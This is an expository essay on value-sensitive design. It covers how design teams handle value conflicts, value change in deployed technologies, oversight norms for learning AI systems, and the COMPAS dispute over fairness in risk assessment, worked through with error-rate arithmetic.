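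Jacobs and Huldtgren think that designers should answer both objections by stating the ethical theory they rely on. They argue that even if everyone held a value, it would not follow that people should hold it, or that it should outweigh another value in a particular design. A theory can supply the missing argument, and naming it also shows readers whose moral judgement they are getting.

Jacobs and Huldtgren compare three kinds of theory. The first starts from a general principle, such as the utilitarian principle of producing the most good, and applies it to the case. They find such principles too abstract to tell a designer what to do. The second relies on comparison with cases on which people already agree. But judging that a new case resembles an old one in the relevant respect already requires a principle for deciding which respect is relevant.

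Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore prefer *mid-level* theories, which consist of several principles for a particular field. The best-known example is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's theory of medical ethics, which includes a principle of respect for autonomy. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. A utilitarian and a Kantian may accept the same principles for different reasons, as in an overlapping consensus. Designers can make the principles more specific with Richardson's method, which van de Poel also uses. The theory should also be simple enough for a team without a trained philosopher to use.

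The weakness of mid-level theories, which Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge, is that people rank and balance the principles differently. A team with two conflicting values could end up with two conflicting principles. Jacobs and Huldtgren leave the choice of theory to the designers. Another candidate they mention is the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what people are able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* develops that option. If two teams can defend opposite designs by choosing different theories, stating those theories makes their choices easier to criticise but does not show which team is right.

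Aimee van Wynsberghe's work on healthcare robots is an example of such a commitment. She bases her version of the method on care ethics and its four elements of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and has designers take account of the setting, the task and the type of robot. Kozlovski, in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, observes that she seems to assume this will resolve any value conflict. That is doubtful, because care ethics can explain why two values matter without determining which matters more. For example, a robot might lift patients more safely than a nurse can, which is a gain in competence, but leave the nurse with fewer occasions to notice that a patient is in pain, which is a loss in attentiveness.

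### Is moral uncertainty an answer?

Van de Poel replies jointly to Manders-Huits, who finds too little moral theory in the approach, and to Borning and Muller, who find too much confidence in universal values. These complaints seem opposite, but he suggests that both reflect a broader problem: designers work among people who disagree about values, and nobody can be certain which moral theory is correct. He therefore thinks it would be undesirable for design for values to commit itself to a single theory.

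Both complaints can be justified at once, because a method can put forward a list of universal values without an argument for it. Van de Poel's reply does succeed against anyone who wants the approach to have one official theory. A public hospital that designed its records system on strictly utilitarian grounds would struggle to defend the design to patients who reject utilitarianism, and the design might also turn out to be wrong.

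The reply does not answer Jacobs and Huldtgren, however, because they ask only that each team adopt a theory and say which, not that the whole approach adopt the same one. A design team that is unsure about morality still needs a way to choose between a patient's privacy and a nurse's quick access to the file, just as a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis still needs a sensible way to choose a treatment.

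A design team that is uncertain which ethical theory is right can look for requirements that several plausible theories support. Users of Spiekermann's value-based engineering do something similar when they consult three theories in turn. Mid-level principles serve the same purpose. This is often enough to exclude a bad design, but not when the theories diverge. Suppose a tracing app would save many lives only if it collected people's contacts without their consent. A utilitarian might accept this and a Kantian would probably refuse. The team then has to take a side, and its uncertainty gives it no reason to prefer either one.

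Van de Poel has a better answer to the complaint about authority. He proposes that the stakeholders examine their values together, in a collective moral deliberation, and denies that designers or their clients may decide for themselves which of those values count. This spreads authority more widely, but it also brings back the problem of who gets invited and who is good at arguing.

Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer had earlier proposed a more direct solution. According to *Ethics and Values in Design*, they wanted design teams to include a "values advocate" who would clarify values and deliberately build them into the product. The advocate could speak up for people who are absent. But somebody appoints and pays the advocate, and it is unclear why an engineer who disagrees should defer to one. Manders-Huits and Zimmer reported difficulty defining this role when they tried to bring ethics into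 two technical design communities.

Few teams use an ethical theory in practice, despite the demand for one. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to artificial intelligence and found only two that derived their values from an explicit ethical theory. For most values, the studies drew more often on the literature or the researchers' own moral starting points than on stakeholders, as Borning and Muller might have expected.

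Resolving tensions between values is supposed to be one of the method's aims, but Cociancig and Heuer report that researchers rarely used an explicit procedure to do so. They describe one exception, a study in which Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had participants evaluate the importance of different values and ranked the values accordingly. Others can at least check this procedure, but it ranks what people prefer, so Manders-Huits's objection would also apply to it.

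### Power on shared platforms

A team may settle all these questions and still be unable to build what it decided on. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), co-authored by van den Hoven, lists open problems identified by researchers who met in Leiden in 2016. The first is "Accounting for Power".

In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (2021), Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues in Hamburg argue that digital platforms make this problem worse. Value-sensitive design is easiest to apply to a product that one team controls, but a phone app depends on an operating system, an app store and their rules, all of which belong to someone else.

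Apple's treatment of location data shows what this means for app makers. Some apps got around the limits on location tracking by reading the hardware addresses of the devices an iPhone was connected to and looking them up in public databases, which gave an approximate position. In 2017 Apple cut off access to these addresses. This protected users, but it also disabled honest apps that helped people manage their networks. Their makers might have found a way to protect privacy and keep the apps working, but Apple's decision ruled that out.

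Apple later let users decide each time whether an app could have their location, and required apps to ask permission before tracking them. Both changes favour the view of privacy as control. An app maker who sees privacy as contextual integrity, and thinks some tracking is wrong even with consent, can add stricter rules but still has to build Apple's consent screen. Developers can protest publicly or form coalitions, but Apple makes the decision. Many users will be glad of the result, but their approval does not settle whether one company should choose a conception of privacy for everybody.

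Jacobs and colleagues identify four factors that determine how much such power affects a design team:

- how many parties share control of the system
- whether the team works on its core, like Apple, or on its periphery, like an app maker
- when others can intervene, since a platform can change its rules after an app is finished
- which part of the work they can influence: the analysis of values, the study of stakeholders or the technology itself

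A team that goes through these factors at the start can at least find out whose agreement it needs, and might add the platform's owner to its list of stakeholders.

Sharing control more widely changes the problem but does not remove it. Bitcoin and Ethereum record transactions on a *blockchain*, a database that many computers maintain jointly, and no single owner can change the rules of either network. A change to Bitcoin's rules needs support from developers, currency exchanges, people who hold the currency, and a large share of the "miners", whose computers validate the transactions. Even the number of transactions in a block can start an argument about values. Anyone may propose a change to the code, but in most of the larger systems a small group of core developers has extra rights and oversees the process. The values under discussion include sustainability, because Bitcoin mining uses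 a great deal of electricity. But people who suffer from the resulting pollution and own neither coins nor mining computers have no practical way to force a change.

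## When values change after a technology is in use

Even a team that controls its whole product and has everyone's agreement can settle only the conflicts it knows about. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) gives the example of ride-sharing apps such as Uber. Their designers had to think about privacy and transparency, but it became clear that the apps contributed to violence against women, including sexual assault, rape and murder, only after people were using them. The companies then added better driver screening, an emergency button and a way to share ride details with trusted contacts.

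Van de Poel separates three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may have taken too little care, they may have lacked knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may have depended on choices that other people had yet to make. Uber looks like a case of too little care, since the danger of getting into a stranger's car was well known. The extra use of efficient light bulbs, known as a rebound effect, depended on what buyers decided. Van de Poel admits that the causes can be hard to tell apart, even afterwards. The distinction matters because better preparation can prevent only the consequences that come from too little care.

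Sometimes the values also change. Engineers built many of today's energy and transport systems before sustainability was a central value, and their successors are struggling to make those systems sustainable. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, calls this kind of change a "blind spot" in its summary of a project that van de Poel led.

### Five kinds of value change

Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, proposed a classification that he and his colleagues have used since. It has five types.

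| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges in society | Sustainability became prominent in the second half of the twentieth century |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Noise from wind turbines turned out to affect the health of people living nearby |
| The relative importance of values | Car designers first concentrated on the people in the car, and later gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians |
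| The conceptualisation of a value | Google Glass made people think of privacy in terms of shared space as well as data |
| The specification of a value | A safe ship made of plastics or composites has to meet different requirements from a safe steel ship |

Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish value change from value conflict, but a change in values can reopen a conflict that designers had settled. For example, if pedestrian safety comes to matter more, the case for a heavy car weakens, even though the car has not changed.

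The types overlap. Van der Weij and colleagues accept that one could also describe the car example as a new specification of safety that includes bystanders. For a manufacturer, the label matters less than noticing that its old requirements no longer cover what people mean by a safe car.

One of the five examples is Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles. When people tried it out on a small scale, others felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied how people discussed the device online. The three conceptions of privacy that van de Poel applied to the health app (secrecy, control and contextual integrity) all concern information. None of them easily explains why someone would feel uncomfortable at dinner opposite a person wearing the device when it is not collecting any information.

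A sceptic could reply that the dinner guest is uneasy only because they cannot tell whether the camera is on. A reliable indicator light would then solve the problem, and privacy would still be about information. But if the guest remains uneasy with the light off, the complaint is about the shared space. It reflects an older idea of privacy, as having a room of one's own, which had lost ground as people came to associate privacy with data.

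Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain such shifts. They regard values as tools that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge situations. A new technology can create what Dewey called an *indeterminate situation*, one that feels wrong before anyone can say what the problem is. People then try to judge it by the values they already have. The dinner guest starts with privacy in the sense of data protection, finds that it doesn't fit, and broadens the value until it does. The guest can then use the broader value to judge the next device.

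### Adaptable, flexible or robust

Designers can try to foresee such changes by writing scenarios. For example, if people go on owning and controlling their cars while software does more of the driving, responsibility for accidents may become more important. If self-driving cars become a form of public transport, accessibility and fairness may matter more, and individual control less. Because designers can't foresee everything, van de Poel also recommends making technology adaptable, flexible in use and robust, so that later changes are easier to deal with.

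To see how they differ, suppose a thermostat learns a household's habits, sets the temperature by itself and sends its data to the manufacturer. The household later comes to care more about privacy or saving energy.

The thermostat is *adaptable* if someone can change the device itself, for instance by installing software that keeps the data in the house. The manufacturer has to pay for years of support, and the household has to trust the manufacturer, because a later update can restore the data connection that an earlier one removed.

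A technology is *flexible in use* if a household can use the same device differently, for instance by turning the heating down by hand. But people can also turn it up and waste energy. In other products, flexibility can be dangerous. Van de Poel's example is a chainsaw that runs only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which makes it much harder for users to saw off a hand. He thinks this safety justifies the lost freedom, but that designers should often give users more freedom, partly because later users may have different priorities.

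*Value robustness* requires no change to the device or to how people use it. The thermostat serves the household well enough even if the household's priorities change, but this usually means accepting somewhat lower performance today. Van der Weij and colleagues distinguish value robustness from *technical* robustness, which *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* explains as the ability to keep working in changed circumstances. The two can conflict, because engineers may make a device technically robust by restricting how people can alter or use it.

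To find a value-robust design, van der Weij and colleagues would have designers list several sets of values and choose the option that scores best on average across them. They also describe such a design as "good enough" under each set, which is a different test. These invented scores show why:

| Household's main concern | Learning thermostat | Simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 10 | 7 |
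| Saving energy | 10 | 7 |
| Privacy | 2 | 7 |
| **Average** | **7.3** | **7** |

The learning thermostat has the higher average score, but it fails badly if the household comes to care most about privacy. Only the simple thermostat is good enough in every case. Averaging also assumes that the scores share a common scale, so it has the same problem as direct trade-offs. A designer who wants protection against an unknown future would do better to satisfice.

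### Tracing values in texts

Designers have to notice a change before they can respond to it. Large surveys of values can show trends in a whole society, but they provide little information about a particular technology. In 2022, Tristan de Wildt, van de Poel and Emile Chappin proposed that researchers look for value change in large collections of texts. They demonstrated the approach on the five types, mainly for energy technologies.

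They used probabilistic topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. An article about emissions, scarce resources and future generations may be about sustainability without containing the word, so a search for the word would miss it. The researchers decide which groups of words indicate a value and then track how often these appear in documents about a technology from year to year. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend regularly using ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in written sources in this way, once a product is on the market.

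If the share of articles on wind turbines that discuss health rose from 2 to 12 per cent over ten years, that would suggest that health had become relevant to the technology. But the increase might also come from a new research grant, and the articles might conclude that turbines are harmless. The figures would leave out people who live near a turbine but never publish anything. Counting articles is therefore better suited to testing a suspicion that a value has become relevant than to replacing interviews.

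### Can a designer drop an inconvenient value?

Even a perfect measurement would show only that people's values had changed, and a company could abuse this. If protecting privacy is expensive, the company could wait until its customers are used to being tracked, announce that their values have changed, and redesign its product accordingly.

Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, separates the description of a change in values from its moral assessment. A change in what people value may be moral progress, moral regress or neither, or we may not know enough to judge. His example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands, where 40 per cent of women used it by 1976. Views about sex changed a great deal in those years, but he thinks that what was morally acceptable did not necessarily change too. People may have been wrong before, or may be wrong now.

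He suggests treating value change as a change in *justified* beliefs about what is valuable. New information or experience can justify such a change. Evidence that turbine noise makes people ill, for example, is a reason to count health among the relevant values. The cost of protecting privacy gives a company a reason to wish that privacy mattered less, but it isn't evidence that privacy does matter less.

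Customers' tolerance of tracking is also weak evidence. Van de Poel draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others support it. For example, surveys in several countries have found that female genital cutting is widespread although few people approve of it. Customers might likewise put up with tracking because they assume nobody else minds.

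This answers the objection in principle, but somebody still has to judge whether a change is justified. In an example from *Addressing Value Tensions*, a woman is at first uneasy about monitoring her grandmother through a wearable device, but she comes to value the reassurance and connection and checks it often. Her experience may give her good reason to think differently about monitoring, but the privacy at stake is her grandmother's. The flexible device makes it easy for her to act on her new values without asking her grandmother.

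Most of the Delft examples involve a new demand, such as health or pedestrian safety, without the removal of an old one. Social media is a partial exception, since freedom of speech came to matter less there relative to truth and the prevention of harm. A platform that wanted to reverse this shift could also appeal to changing values. The obvious safeguard is to make protections harder to remove than to add, and to include the people they protect in the decision. An adaptable design does not provide this safeguard by itself.

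### Systems that go on learning

Software that learns after release, unlike the fixed software in a thermostat, can change without anyone deciding to update it, and may stop embodying the values its designers gave it. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the problem with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra checks.

The designers want the network to be free from bias, so they remove ethnicity from its inputs. Postcodes can also indicate ethnicity, so the designers may have to remove those too. The network can learn prejudices from the decisions of experienced officials. Even if it learns instead from which checks uncovered fraud, it may still behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the network. The designers can reduce the risk by training the network for fairness as well as fraud detection,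 but they cannot rule out bias in advance.

Umbrello and van de Poel therefore change the method in three ways. The first is to add norms written for AI, taken from seven principles that Luciano Floridi and colleagues drew up for "AI for social good". One norm is to remove irrelevant variables and their proxies, which the tax office has already done. Others require explanations that people can understand, which may rule out some kinds of machine learning. The most useful norm here is to state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and to introduce the system in small steps. The tax office might, for instance, require that the rate of wrongly selected returns differ by no more than two percentage points between ethnic groups, and try the network in one region first.

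They also ask designers to promote some positive good, drawn from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, in addition to respecting values such as fairness. They insist on both because a system could avoid every listed harm and still be useless, and a worthy goal can be used to excuse a system that violates basic principles.

Finally, they extend the four-phase design process over the system's whole life, so the tax office has to keep testing the network after its release. This is sensible but difficult, because testing whether the network treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the ethnicity of the people it selects, information the designers took out to prevent bias. An independent auditor could hold these data separately, at some risk to privacy.

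### Meta-values

Monitoring is of little use if nobody can correct the problems it reveals. In his 2023 chapter, van de Poel therefore proposes *meta-values*, which limit how a system may evolve rather than what it may do at a given moment. His main candidates are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can go back to one that behaved acceptably. They would also need to know how and why the system changed, because otherwise the same problem might recur.

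Designers should build in these meta-values as hard constraints that the system cannot unlearn. Van de Poel does not include fairness or avoiding harm among them. What counts as fair depends more on context and is more likely to change, so a fixed definition might lock in a mistake. He thinks designers should handle these values in the ordinary way and keep them open to revision.

Some researchers would rather give AI systems the ability to reason morally and let them regulate themselves. Van de Poel objected in 2023 that artificial moral intelligence was still far off, an argument that weakens as AI improves. He also objected that, however capable the systems are, adding complex mechanisms to gain control often creates new ways for things to go wrong, and that a system that supervises its own development may leave people less able to intervene.

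Van de Poel acknowledges that reversibility has limits. The tax office can restore last year's network, but that does not undo the investigations that this year's network started. Meta-values can also conflict with ordinary values. A stored version may retain traces of personal data that someone has since asked the office to delete, and then reversibility conflicts with privacy. A hard constraint would put reversibility above every other value, and van de Poel's own account of value conflict gives reasons to be wary of that. His proposal is more convincing as a strong presumption in favor of reversibility, at least where the stored versions contain sensitive data.

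### The decision to deploy

Somebody has to decide whether to put a system into use after it is designed and before it can be monitored. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, argue that value-sensitive design gives too little guidance on this decision. They focus on systems through which government bodies combine their data. A city might link transport and environmental data to run a low-emission zone, and some groups could then face more surveillance than others. Once such a system is running, its technical rules determine who can access which data and who is accountable for the results, and these arrangements are hard to change.

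Van de Wal and colleagues find three gaps in the method. It does not specify when a value creates a binding obligation, it relies on stakeholders' agreement without justifying that agreement's authority, and it has no systematic way to resolve conflicts. They want norms that officials must apply before deploying a system. These norms would help officials decide whether to automate a process fully, combine automation with human decisions, judge each case separately, add safeguards or not deploy the system.

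Their evidence is a literature review. They searched for "Value Sensitive Design", narrowed down the 94 publications they found, added work on governance, and based their final analysis on fourteen papers. This shows that critics keep making the same complaints, but not how often real deployments go wrong as a result. The complaint about conflicts is also less fair to Delft than to Friedman, since van de Poel's combined procedure does give an order of steps and allows that not making the product may be the right answer. But that procedure is meant for designers, and it does not set out what a minister or a city council must be able to justify to the public before switching a system on.

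These norms do not exist yet, and whoever writes them will have to deal with two conflicting recommendations. Van de Wal and colleagues want officials to decide which values take priority before a system makes that priority permanent, while van de Poel wants to keep systems open to change because priorities change. Officials could do some of both by approving a system for a limited time. Van de Poel recommends treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment, and asking whether the experiment is acceptable rather than whether the technology is. The city could approve its data-sharing system for two years, on condition that it can still withdraw access to the data, and then decide again. That condition would have to be enforced from the start, because refusing a renewal will get harder as more agencies come to depend on the shared data.

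## Criminal risk-assessment tools

Deploying a system is an especially serious decision when its mistakes can deprive people of their freedom. A risk-assessment tool is a procedure, now usually software, that scores how likely a person is to do something such as reoffend. Police officers, probation officers and judges use these scores to help decide whom to watch, whom to release and how long to keep someone in prison.

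### From the questionnaire to the courtroom

In 2018 the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, a tool from Oxford University. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), a probation officer enters thirteen characteristics of a suspect or offender, such as age, sex, income and drug use. The software weights each answer and calculates the probability that the person will reoffend within two years. It also shows a risk category. For reoffending of any kind, a probability of 30 to 50 per cent is medium and anything higher is high.

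The officer compares the result with their own assessment and either adopts it or gives reasons for departing from it. The officer then advises the prosecutor or the court, and the judge decides on the sentence. The software's scores do reach the courtroom, and the inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec.

COMPAS, which the company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to American courts, uses 137 features to predict whether a defendant will commit another offence within two years. Hayes and colleagues retell a case that the news organisation ProPublica reported. A man had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in jail. The judge saw the man's high COMPAS score and sentenced him to about two years. On appeal, after one of the creators of COMPAS testified, the judge reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given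 a year and a half.

The labels can also mislead the people who act on them. Dutch officers use another tool, STATIC-99R, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It labels a risk "high" from about 20 per cent, while OxRec's threshold for general reoffending is 50 per cent, and officers see only the label. Chicago police kept a list of people at risk of shooting someone or being shot. According to research that Hayes and colleagues cite, people on the list were 233 times more likely than the average resident to become homicide victims, but their absolute risk was still low, as only 0.7 per cent of them were killed in the year studied.

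### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did afterward, and found that the tool made different mistakes about Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 47.7% |

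Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because it predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The journalists answered that a tool cannot be fair if it makes serious errors more often about one ethnic group than about another (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020, *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*).

The two sides' figures can both be correct because they start from different groups of defendants. ProPublica started with those who did not reoffend and asked what share of them COMPAS had labelled higher risk, which is the *false positive rate*. Northpointe's defence can be understood as starting with those labelled higher risk and asking what share of them reoffended, which is the *predictive value*. A judge using the scores wants the predictive value to be the same for everyone, because otherwise the same label means different things for different defendants.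 A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

So the two sides disagree about how to specify a single value, fairness. A tool usually cannot satisfy both kinds of equality at once.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy both sides

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the reason in 2017. Two more quantities matter. The *base rate* is the share of a group that reoffends, and the *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels lower risk. For any group, the following holds:

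false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × (1 − miss rate)

One can check the formula by counting people. The base rate and the miss rate determine how many reoffenders the tool flags as higher risk. The predictive value then determines how many non-reoffenders it also flags. Dividing that number by the total number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate.

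In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50 per cent reoffend, compared with 30 per cent in group B. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the tool labels high-risk reoffend (its predictive value), and it fails to flag 40 per cent of those who reoffend (its miss rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
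| All the people it flags | 500 | 300 |
| People it flags wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **about 17%** |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to get one if they are in group A than if they are in group B.

The designers could require a false positive rate of 17 per cent in group A too. If they kept the predictive value at 60 per cent, the tool could flag only about 129 of the 500 reoffenders in that group, and the miss rate would rise to 74 per cent. Or they could let the false positive rate in group B rise to 40 per cent and leave the miss rates unchanged. The tool would then correctly flag 180 reoffenders in group B but wrongly flag 280 other people, and the predictive value there would fall to 39 per cent. A judge would have to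 interpret the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

A more accurate tool narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates but doesn't close it. With a predictive value of 90 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4.3 per cent. The ratio is still 7 to 3, because it depends only on the groups' base rates when they share a predictive value and a miss rate. The false positive rates are then equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

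A tool's predictive value should also be judged against the base rate, because if a court flagged defendants by tossing a coin, the share of flagged people who reoffended would be about the base rate. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the people COMPAS flagged reoffended. Hayes and colleagues call this only slightly better than tossing a coin, but the base rate need not be 50 per cent. In group B, where it is 30 per cent, a predictive value of 60 per cent is twice what a coin would achieve.

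Base rates are open to doubt because the data often record arrests rather than crimes. Hayes and colleagues cite a study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who compared police data on drug arrests in Oakland, California, with survey data on drug use. The arrests clustered in poor, non-white areas, while drug use appeared more evenly spread. When Lum and Isaac ran the arrest data through PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, it predicted crime in the same areas. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its members will count as reoffenders for the same behaviour. A tool could then have equal predictive values across groups in the data partly because closer policing had confirmed its predictions.

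### Which methods help

Some of the methods for dealing with value conflicts can help people decide what to do about this arithmetic, though none of them can change it.

The dispute is about how to specify fairness, which makes *respecification* a natural approach, but neither specification passes Richardson's test, which requires every design that meets the requirement to also serve the value. A tool with equal predictive values can still put far more innocent people from one group at risk of detention. A lottery that flags half of all defendants at random has equal false positive rates and equal miss rates across groups, but detaining people on that basis would be unjust. A designer who drops one of the two requirements just to end the argument weakens fairness.

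Changing what happens to the people the tool flags may help more. Hayes and colleagues mention a proposal to use scores like those of COMPAS to find people who need more support when they leave prison. The error rates would be just as unequal, but people wrongly flagged would be offered help they did not need instead of spending more time in prison.

*Satisficing* can at least make the choice explicit. A legislature could require that, in every group, at most 20 per cent of the people who would not reoffend get a high-risk label and at least 60 per cent of high-risk labels are correct. In the example, group B already meets both requirements. To meet them in group A, the tool would have to miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders. The legislature could then ask whether such a tool is worth having.

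*Cost-benefit analysis* and *direct trade-offs* can help a court system decide how many wrong flags to accept in order to catch one more reoffender, if people are willing to put such a rate on someone's liberty. They don't settle the dispute over COMPAS, because they add up the errors without regard to who bears them. In the example, the total of 320 wrongly flagged people would be the same if all of them came from group A. *Maximin* gives priority to the worst-off group, but a designer who applied it to false positive rates alone would choose a tool that flags nobody. To avoid this, the designer would have to compare the harm to wrongly flagged defendants with the harm to future victims.

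*Innovation* could target the difference in base rates. If people in group A had better access to housing, treatment or work, fewer of them might reoffend, and the conflict would shrink as the two groups' rates moved closer together. Hayes and colleagues report some success in New Orleans with programmes that combined social support and law enforcement. Such programmes count as design in van den Hoven's broad sense, but a software company cannot carry them out.

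### What value-sensitive design adds to fairness research

Computer scientists who work on fairness usually take a measure of it as given, then alter the training data, the algorithm or its output until the tool satisfies that measure. Simon and colleagues think these researchers could learn more from value-sensitive design than they have, partly because the choice of measure has to be justified. Researchers had proposed more than twenty notions of fairness within a few years, and a programmer who picks one takes a side in a moral dispute, perhaps without noticing.

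The other reason, a complaint that Simon and colleagues report, is that fairness research on machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished these three kinds by their source in 1996. *Preexisting* bias comes from individuals or society, as when arrest records reflect prejudice. *Technical* bias comes from the limits of the technology, as when designers have to turn something qualitative into a number. *Emergent* bias appears only in use, because society's values or knowledge have changed or because the actual users differ from those the designers expected.

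This is sound advice about what to investigate, but it does not settle which measure of fairness designers should choose. In an empirical investigation, they could ask defendants, victims and judges which errors they fear most. These groups would presumably give different answers, and the designers would still have to decide whose answer to act on.

Value-sensitive design also benefits from Chouldechova's formula. A designer who drew up a values hierarchy for COMPAS could put "equal predictive value" and "equal false positive rates" side by side under fairness, but would need the formula to see that a tool can rarely meet both, because the diagram would not show it.

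### Seven values and a target

Hayes and colleagues offer designers a way to consider several values at once. Their study is a purely conceptual investigation, without interviews or software. They base their choice of seven values partly on general lists for AI and information systems, and partly on the duty of the police and courts to respect the rights of suspects as well as protect victims. They sort the values by whether each one supports the others.

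| Role | Values | Relation to the other values |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Accuracy, ownership | They mainly help to achieve other values |
| Intermediary | Accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy | They depend on some values and support others |
| Final | Autonomy | The other values support it, directly or indirectly |

Accuracy supports fairness because a tool that is wrong about a group can lead officials to discriminate against it. But a tool can be highly accurate and still be useless. Hayes and colleagues borrow an example from the data scientist Colleen McCue, in which a program predicts that no robbery will ever escalate into an assault. The program could be right 95 per cent of the time, but it would miss every robbery that did escalate.

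The classification does not quite fit autonomy. Hayes and colleagues call autonomy a final value, both for the people a tool scores and for the officials who use it. But they also say that the officials' autonomy supports accountability, since people can better answer for a decision that was really theirs. That would make the officials' autonomy an intermediary value.

The main tensions are between transparency and ownership, transparency and privacy, and fairness and accuracy. Northpointe kept the weights in COMPAS secret to protect its product, so defendants could not check how the tool had calculated their scores. If a court published the data behind the scores, it might reveal private information about the people in the data.

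To deal with such tensions, Hayes and colleagues suggest choosing one or two *target values*:

1. The designers choose a value they particularly want to achieve. It should normally be a final or intermediary one, and they should consider the context and any harm that current practice already does.
2. They look at which values support the target and use these to find design strategies.
3. They identify the values that conflict with the target, and what else would suffer if they gave these up.
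4. They repeat the exercise with another target, and make sure that all seven values receive at least a minimum of respect.

If the target is transparency, for example, the designers might give officials more freedom to depart from the score, because officials with real discretion can be asked to explain their decisions. They would also see that publishing personal data harms privacy, and therefore the fairness and autonomy that privacy supports. This helps designers avoid solving one problem while causing others. But Hayes and colleagues do not say what the minimum level of respect is, and a team that chose fairness as its target would still not know whether to use ProPublica's definition of fairness or Northpointe's.

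### Are the conflicts really contingent?

Hayes and colleagues think the conflicts among their seven values depend on the technical solution and are not inherent. Some of the evidence about COMPAS supports them. Its questionnaire asks who raised the defendant and whether the parents separated, and in the United States the answers can indicate race. Removing these questions might make a tool fairer but less accurate. However, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. A court that used this formula could drop the family questions without losing accuracy. It would also protect privacy better, since it would have no good reason to collect COMPAS's other 135 features.

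The conflict over error rates is different. It also sets fairness against accuracy, so it is a conflict between values, even though Hayes and colleagues might reply that it lies within fairness and that they only discussed conflicts between values. When the designers in the example lowered the false positive rate in group A to 17 per cent, the total number of errors in that group rose from 400 to about 457. As long as fairness means equal false positive rates and the base rates differ, designers can expect to lose accuracy in this way.

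This conflict depends on facts about society. It isn't inherent, because it would disappear if the two groups reoffended at the same rate, but designers can't remove it with a better technique unless their tool never flags anyone wrongly. The distinction between values and technical solutions leaves out these social facts, so a team told that its conflict is "contingent" may spend years looking for an algorithm that cannot exist.

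### Guidelines whose values clash

In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) doubts that a list of values can guide decisions about sentencing tools without some way of handling conflicts. He distinguishes three kinds. A *conceptual* conflict is between different interpretations of one value, as in the COMPAS dispute. An *internal* conflict is between two values on the list. An *external* conflict is between a value on the list and one missing from it.

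External conflicts are easy to overlook. Petersen imagines guidelines that never mention the well-being of victims. Under them, a tool could respect privacy and transparency but lead courts to release many people who then commit crimes. Similarly, Hayes and colleagues discuss the need to balance autonomy against safety, but their seven values do not include public safety, which is the main reason for having such tools.

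Petersen also separates *superficial* conflicts, which disappear once people specify the values more carefully, from *genuine* ones. Suppose a company has the most accurate sentencing tool but will sell it only if it can keep the workings secret. The conflict between accuracy and transparency is superficial if transparency requires only that some people can inspect the tool, but genuine if defendants have a right to see for themselves how it works.

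Philosophers have proposed resolving genuine conflicts by ranking the values, but Petersen found no detailed ranking for AI. They have also proposed accepting only one ultimate value, such as well-being, and treating the rest as means to it. People would then disagree about what well-being is and whether secrecy promotes it, so officials would face much the same dispute. Petersen therefore prefers to accept that some conflicts have no single right answer and to leave the decision to democratic deliberation, after everyone the tool affects has been heard.

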